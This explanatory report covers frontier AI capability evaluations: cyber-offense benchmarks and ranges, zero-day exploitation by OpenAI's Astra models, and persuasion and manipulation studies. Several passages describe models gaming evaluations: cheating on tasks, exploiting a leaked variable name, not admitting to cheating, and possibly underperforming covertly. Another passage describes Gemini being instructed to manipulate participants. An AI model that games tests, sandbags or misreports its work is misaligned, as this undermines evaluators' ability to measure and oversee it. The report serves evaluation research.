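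Refusals can hide ability too. In one OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Leaving out the refused questions, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does in its own tests, would give about 86%. Astra therefore falls below the threshold or passes it depending on how refusals are scored. OpenAI uses the 90% figure as a cautious upper bound. Companies can also test a version of the model with little or no training to refuse, which is more informative because evaluators can see its answers instead of guessing what they would have been.

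The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant attacker could realistically manage. It also suggests leaving a margin for better techniques, or giving a result an expiry date, because people often find new ways to use a model within months of its release. Testers who isolate a model from the internet for safety should also allow for the missing access. Gekker and colleagues point out that most real attackers can look things up.

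A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or deliberately underperform, which would make the gap look too large. Evaluators compare results from different kinds of test and look for unexplained low scores, but OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

### Why a gap can look too small

A model can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The simplest cause is contamination, where the test or its answers were in the model's training data. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract hidden text from a file. It wrote a command and the file's correct contents without running the command, then submitted the right answer from memory.

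OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on publicly known browser flaws, partly reflects its memory of such flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different known flaw in the same software, and used that one to succeed. This takes skill in building exploits, but not in finding unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

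Writing new questions is the usual remedy for contamination. Altering old ones can also work if the changes are deep enough. Gekker and colleagues suggest that recognising the original should be harder than solving the new version, though they admit that this is difficult to check.

Models also find shortcuts. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without knowing how many there were. Some versions worked out that there was only one from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the models' transcripts and has retired the test, partly because of this shortcut.

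Deliberate cheating makes a score even harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts, according to figures reported by R&D World.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
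| Left out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success makes the gap look too small, because the model may not be able to do the assigned task. Counting it as failure can make the gap look too large, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. The best remedy is to remove the shortcut and rerun the test, but testers have to notice the shortcut first. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. OpenAI now uses another AI system to confirm that each successful exploit on one of its hacking tests used the intended flaw.

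When the threshold concerns hardened targets, missing defences inflate a test result just as a shortcut does. AISI's simulated networks have no security staff trying to stop the attack, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI says Mythos Preview's success shows that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but doesn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The networks still had no security staff or penalties for alarms when AISI tested openly downloadable models in July 2026.

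Even a test on real software can leave out part of the defence. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, and it did so in another 12 hours. The first success alone would have shown only that Astra could break into a less protected browser than the one real attackers face.

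### When a test stops measuring the gap

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Someone who treats full marks on an easy test as proof of a dangerous capability will think a model is closer to the threshold than it is. Saturation can also make a new model seem further from the threshold than it is. If it and an earlier model both score 99%, they look equally capable, even if the new one could do far more on a harder test, and a company might wrongly extend its old safety judgement to the new model.

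Saturation has become common. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". OpenAI has retired both tests it used to judge whether a model had reached its High level for hacking. AISI has kept its collection of short hacking tasks usable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, although it knows the limit understates what they can do. The limit lets AISI compare models over time but makes the scores a poor guide to how far the best models are from an absolute threshold.

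The usual response is to write harder tests, which is slow and expensive when experts need days to complete the tasks and someone has to time them. The added difficulty also has to be relevant to the threat scenario. A larger network with no defenders would leave room for higher scores for a while, but it would reveal little more about whether a model can break into a hospital's well-defended network.

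The same test can understate a model's capability in one way and overstate it in another, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview on the simulated company network, the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. But the network had no defenders, so the score probably overstates how well the model would do against hardened targets. The net error is unknown, because a test with more tokens would still not show how the model behaves when someone is trying to stop it. AISI plans to test this by building networks with active monitoring and staff who respond during an attack.

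## Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws

Until April 2026, no model had finished an attack on even AISI's weakly defended corporate test network. By December, AISI had built a much better protected network, though still without security staff, and two OpenAI models had broken into it in every run they completed.

Analysts had singled out the ability to find and exploit zero-days because exploits that work on hardened targets were scarce and expensive. An attacker who has paid for months of an expert's time has reason to save the exploit for a more valuable target than a regional hospital. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported on an April open letter to business leaders in which Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, made a similar point. She wrote that the most serious attacks had for years relied on "a small number of highly skilled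 criminals", and that AI models were becoming capable of the same work.

### Four abilities and the tests that cover them

"Finding and exploiting flaws" covers several abilities, and a model can be much better at one than at another.

| Ability | What the model has to do | Tests that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Spot a weakness that nobody has pointed out to it | SEC-bench Pro; searches of real code |
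| Building an exploit | Turn a flaw that the testers supply into a working break-in | ExploitBench; ExploitGym |
| Chaining exploits | Combine flaws to get through several layers of protection | OpenAI's expert-led browser test |
| Running a whole intrusion | Get from a starting point to a final goal across many computers | The Last Ones; Cooling Tower; CyScenarioBench; Zero Energy |

Chaining flaws matters because well-protected products have more than one layer of defense. A browser, for example, runs the code in web pages inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes control of the code inside the sandbox usually needs another flaw to get out.

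OpenAI's internal test Sandbox Bench and Irregular's FrontierCyber can both require a model to find a flaw and then exploit it. This is closer to what an attacker does, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether the model failed to find the flaw or failed to exploit it.

The first two abilities matter most for the hospital group, and chaining matters where a product has several layers. The whole-intrusion tests are more relevant to a novice, who lacks all four abilities.

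### From puzzles to whole networks

In late 2025, companies still relied heavily on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on these challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical.

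Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In AISI's tests, the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them a year earlier.

AISI also used two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

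| Model | The Last Ones, completed runs | Cooling Tower, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development. AISI's first published results came from an earlier checkpoint than the one Project Glasswing's members received, so for about a month the public figures understated the capability of the model that organisations were using. AISI concluded that a later checkpoint of the same model can change its estimates, even without a new release.

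Over the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol set the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Open-weight models were slightly behind. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble carrying out such a long plan. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

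These results are strong evidence that models can complete a long attack, but only weak evidence that they can find and exploit zero-days. AISI's staff had built the weaknesses into both networks for an attacker to find.

### A clear jump in exploiting flaws, and an unclear one in finding them

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its wide release had not led to a catastrophe. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each ability.

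Epoch AI measured exploitation by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. On this index, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked similar partly because people were comparing GPT-5.5 with the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to full marks on many of the tests then in use.

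AI systems appear to be good at finding software flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the best models had done the equivalent of a year of its security testing in under three weeks.

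Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, and organisations that suddenly spend far more on searching their code will find more flaws even if the new model is no better at searching than the old one. Epoch AI cites the start-up AISLE, which claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This suggests that the extra spending explains some of the results. It doesn't prove that the small models could have done the same work, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program.

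The most sceptical report came from the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools.

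Epoch AI concludes from this that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. That seems right for curl, but curl is weaker evidence about other software. If careful people have already removed nearly all the flaws from a program, an excellent tool and a good one will both find almost nothing. A hospital's remote-access software may never have been checked that carefully, and the difference between the two tools could be large there. A better test would give an older and a newer model the same unexamined code and the same budget.

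Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was better at judging how serious a flaw was and raised fewer false alarms, since a model that can build an exploit can check whether the flaw is real. Both advantages save people time, which matters as much to attackers as to defenders. A small criminal group, for example, may have no expert to work out which of 500 suspected flaws are real.

### How OpenAI reached its decision on Astra

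OpenAI had only a few days of test results when it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

The Critical threshold has two alternative conditions, one for zero-day exploits against many hardened systems and one for whole attacks that use new strategies. OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the designation is close to the exploit condition, and most of its published evidence also concerns exploits.

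The highest score, from ExploitBench, is the least persuasive part of that evidence. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the source code and the fix, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can find flaws. OpenAI counts the best results from five attempts at each flaw. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort setting. Sol scored 78.5%, according to published figures collected by the software developer Simon Willison.

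OpenAI itself suspects contamination, and results on another benchmark also suggest caution about the perfect score. Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3% on ExploitGym, which covers a wider range of software and counts a success only if the model uses the intended flaw. However, ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of its flaws can lead to a complete break-in. If that also holds for the slightly smaller set that OpenAI used, Astra solved roughly two thirds of the solvable tasks.

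On OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench, which has 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra took full control much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two unreported flaws (zero-days), although the task was only to exploit known ones. These are better evidence than the perfect score because unpublished flaws can't have been in Astra's training data, though both come from a single piece of software.

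Sandbox Bench covers more programs, with 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally. All but one of the flaws in them are zero-days. Astra broke into ten targets and Sol into one. Both models faced the same code, so this is close to the comparison that was missing for Mythos Preview, although the score doesn't separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. The results are weak evidence about hardened targets, because OpenAI doesn't rely on these programs for its own security and surrounds them with stronger protections.

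In the expert-led tests, which targeted hardened software, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and built a complete exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. This took 41 hours in all. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

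OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system attack differ slightly. The 1 September announcement describes Astra combining several flaws, while the system card published two days later mentions several discoveries but only one flaw in the final exploit. If the system card is right, only the browser attack demonstrates combining flaws. Both attacks demonstrate the capability the hospital group lacks, which is finding an unknown flaw and exploiting it without expert guidance.

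The group might not have the source code, since makers of commercial software often keep it secret. This secrecy may not protect hospitals for long. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program works without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. The benchmark's programs were private, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

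### Irregular's results and the word "hardened"

Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or prepare a route to a solution, so some challenges require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic setting. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

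| Difficulty that Irregular predicted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Irregular's predictions of difficulty evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for these models, at least below the Elite level. It would therefore be risky to conclude from the table that Astra has only one level left to master.

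One of the flaws Astra found was in the latest release of a widely used open-source database system. An attacker who could reach the database over a network could use the flaw to run commands on the server. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but wrote that what it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

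OpenAI had announced successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two companies' claims are probably compatible, although they seem to contradict each other.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI and Irregular chose different targets. OpenAI is withholding the names and configurations of the products it targeted until their makers have fixed the flaws. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from comparing those targets with Irregular's. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than "hardened". Most definitions would count a browser with its default protections as hardened, but a security team can restrict it further.

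The test conditions also differed. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access. In Irregular's browser challenge, Astra took control of the code that runs web pages, but the testers had switched off the sandbox around that code. Irregular notes that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI's test required Astra to find one, and it did. The same model can therefore be reported as defeating some of a browser's defences in one test and all of them in another.

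Seven failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 35% on such targets. Irregular's result therefore makes it unlikely that Astra can defeat most of them, but Astra may still be able to defeat some.

The larger difficulty for OpenAI is the word "many" in the exploit condition, because the expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system. Astra's other zero-days add breadth, but they were in V8 alone, in software that OpenAI does not rely on for security, or in products that Irregular did not consider fully hardened. Astra had plainly met the parts of the condition about working zero-days and human involvement, based on the evidence public in September. Concluding that it could do this to many hardened systems meant extrapolating from two successes.

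The extrapolation was reasonable. The browser and the operating system are very different software, experts had studied both for years, and Astra needed less than two days for each. A company that waited for ten such successes before calling a model Critical would have weaker safeguards than the model required in the meantime. But the announcement did not mean that Astra could break into almost anything, and Irregular's results are the best evidence that it could not.

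### A hardened network with no planted route

Three months later, on 1 December, AISI published evidence on the whole-attack condition in its results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on its computers that automatically blocks malicious activity.

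AISI did not plant a route through this network. A model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI instructed it only to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

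AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network.

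The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. With no planted weakness to find, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. The work of the rare specialists whom the hospital group can't hire is much more like this than like following a chain of planted weaknesses.

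Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers said the findings supported the view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. They said this was because the models could devise and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets, which corresponds to the whole-attack condition. A government body has therefore backed OpenAI's decision, but largely on different grounds from those OpenAI emphasised in September. Since a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, the doubts about "many" no longer determine whether the models meet the threshold.

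There are still doubts about whether the network was "hardened". AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the software had only the security updates available before September 2026. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they didn't have to break in through the outward-facing computers. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise".

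This limits what Zero Energy adds to the hospital case. The criminal group's main problem is getting past a hospital's outer defences, and the mistake removed most of that problem from the test. The evidence that AI can help with this still comes mainly from the browser, the database and similar targets. AISI's next version will isolate the network better and test models starting both inside and outside it.

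Zero Energy also differs from most organisations' networks. It is small and has no cloud services, no old, forgotten equipment and no real employees who can be tricked. Some of these differences made the test harder than a real attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves, but cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

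AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person guiding the model might each improve them, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But the floor applies only to the test conditions, because AISI ran the models without the public versions' safeguards against hacking, which a criminal would first have to get around.

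At $168 per run, forty intrusions would cost less than $7,000, which the group targeting the hospitals could easily afford. But gaining administrative control of one section is only part of a ransom attack. The group would still have to get in from outside, disable enough of each hospital to force a payment, and do all this before anyone stopped it.

No public test has shown how well these models do when people are trying to stop them. Zero Energy's protective software worked automatically, but nobody investigated alarms, disconnected computers or changed passwords during an attack. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team many chances to do so. The closest evidence comes from Irregular's short tests of avoiding detection, the ability that matters most against live defenders. Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, so this ability had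 hardly improved between the two models, even though they differed greatly at finding and exploiting flaws.

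## Persuading better than human experts

Persuasion is harder to test than a software exploit, which a tester can run to see whether it works. This is partly because people use "superhuman persuasion" to mean anything from out-arguing an average stranger to making anyone do anything. Threat scenarios differ widely in how much persuasive ability they require.

| Level | What the AI could do | Scenario it might be enough for |
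|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Change minds about as well as a typical stranger | Fraud that relies on contacting very many people |
| Human expert | Do better than champion debaters or professional fundraisers | Interference in a close election; fraud against carefully chosen victims |
| Charismatic leader at scale | Win lasting devotion from many people, with a different approach to each | Building a mass movement that acts on the AI's instructions |
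| Unlimited control | Get any person to do anything | Capturing one particular official, whoever that is |

AI has reached the expert level in text conversations, at least in experiments. Nobody has shown AI reaching either of the two higher levels, and there are reasons to doubt that reaching them only takes more of the same skill. Most leaders famous for their charisma rose to power once, in circumstances that suited them, so it's unclear how much of their influence an AI could copy. Unlimited control has no human precedent. An AI in a chat window also lacks much of what people use to influence each other, such as money, status and physical presence, though it might gain some of these through people who already trust it.

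The level of persuasion a scenario needs can depend on a detail as small as how many people would be suitable targets. Winning over one named official might take something close to unlimited control. If any of 50 officials would do, an attacker could approach all of them and concentrate on the few who respond, so expert-level persuasion might be enough.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on the expert level is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, AISI, Stanford and the London School of Economics. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

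In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Software assigned the partner at random, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether it was a person or an AI. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, so the researchers could subtract any change that persuasion didn't cause.

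The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information. On average, the models moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift beyond control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
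| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 extra per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 extra per conversation; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

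All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions by vote and practised beforehand with real participants. They also had a reason to try hard, because they earned a bonus that rose with their results relative to the AI's.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. After allowing for chance, the best of them shifted opinions by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in those experiments. AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten topics. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

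The lead was smaller with participants who knew more about the topic. It was 5.4 points at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 at the 25th. The difference is modest, but it matters for scenarios where the target is a specialist.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues built a coaching tool to let 43 of the debaters learn from the AI, much as chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them. It showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters could also practise against the AI and read its instructions.

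After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that someone could check. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.1 in the second. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.)

Making the AI write shorter replies and send them more slowly had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, a debater typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers limited some of the models to replies of about 55 words and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. These models lost their advantage over the best humans and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

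Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed and length help because they let the AI make more factual claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation, since restricting the AI lowered its scores for strong arguments and for teaching the participant something by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in its scores for being enjoyable or understanding.

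The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, accounting for 75% of the variation. Participants were also almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

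The evidence that making more claims causes persuasion is weaker than the evidence for speed and length. The researchers changed speed and length, but they only observed that persuasive groups made more claims. Something else also seems to be involved. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, but still fewer than five in total. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive.

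The rules of the experiment also slowed the human persuaders. They could not paste text, a rule meant to keep them from using AI, or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send 300 words almost instantly. A well-organised campaign might therefore get some of the AI's advantage without using AI, although choosing the right prepared answer would still take time.

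### Donations, and opinions months later

People can change their opinion on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per participant and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. This ratio is less certain than the 14.7-pence gap, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If it were 11.6 pence, the same gap would make the AI's effect a little over twice as large. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, gives the gap as 10.8 pence, the figure in the June version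 of the paper.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments answered. Five to ten months had passed since their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

The AI's effect was still detectable and the humans' was not. That is impressive for a single 14-minute conversation, and it makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But about 85% of the AI's effect had gone. The effect on donations didn't measurably last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, any extra given by those who had talked to the AI could be explained by chance.

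Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge limits to how far their results extend. The participants were paid volunteers, and people who would avoid such a conversation may react differently. All the conversations were in writing, so the results are weak evidence about persuasion in a courtroom or on a sales call. The persuaders were strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better than either an AI or a debater. Experienced politicians, negotiators and salespeople might also beat the debaters. These limits cast little doubt on the finding that AI beats experts in the setting the researchers tested, but most of the scenarios people fear are very different from that setting.

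### Google's study of manipulation

Debaters mostly persuade by giving reasons, but the scenarios often involve less honest methods. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

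They measured efficacy (how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour) separately from propensity (how often the model used manipulative tactics). They looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of this group, the researchers told the model not to deceive anyone or invent information, and for the other half they told it to use manipulative tactics.

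The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who started on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI was most effective on investments, where the odds of switching were more than three times as high as with the cards, and least effective on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training may have made it duller on health, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

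Behaviour changed less than beliefs. When the model was told to manipulate, 62% of participants staked part of a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read cards. On policy, 40% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34%. The difference in donations to a political cause, 15% against 12%, could be due to chance.

In the policy conversations, where the researchers counted manipulative tactics, Gemini used them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed almost the same share of minds on policy and investment. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. These associations are exploratory, and the AI judge that identified the tactics had good accuracy on clear examples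 but only 57% accuracy on a set of difficult ones.

A company that counted manipulative phrases in its model's output would get a poor estimate of how many people the model could influence. Akbulut and colleagues believe that manipulating someone is wrong whether or not it works, and if they are right, counting the phrases is still worthwhile.

The results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a good reason not to test only British and American volunteers. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, so they show that the populations responded differently overall, not that the AI added more influence in one country than in another. The study also had no human persuaders, so it shows that Gemini can beat a set of cards, a much lower standard than beating a world champion debater.

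### A threshold for manipulation

A model reaches Google's exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. The threshold covers only direct interactions between people and AI (Google DeepMind, 2026), so it doesn't apply to a model that writes propaganda for people to post.

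Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold or come near the lower alert threshold. It based that judgement mainly on an early part of the same research, which had 610 participants in Britain. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, but there was no sign that this made it more effective.

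The finding is a year old and shouldn't be assumed to hold for Google's newest model. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes that model as a substantial advance and notes that Google's safety assessment could not rule out that it had reached some of the thresholds in Google's framework.

It would be hard to say whether any model had crossed the manipulation threshold, because Google doesn't quantify "substantially" or specify how long a change must last. A 13-point shift after one conversation looks substantial, but the same conversation's 1.9-point effect several months later probably doesn't. A persuasion threshold needs to specify a duration, unlike a threshold for exploits, because an attacker who has broken in can do the damage at once. The exception is when the target of persuasion immediately makes an irreversible decision.

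Testers also can't make the test as hard as the real task. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to cause participants serious harm to find out whether a model can. They used invented funds and supplements, and bonuses of a few pounds. Success in such a test can't prove that a model would persuade someone to give up their savings.

### OpenAI removed persuasion and Google added it

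OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about persuasion within five months of each other. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, an iTnews article, reported that OpenAI would no longer check models for this risk before release but would monitor for manipulation afterwards. Google added a manipulation threshold to its AI safety framework that September.

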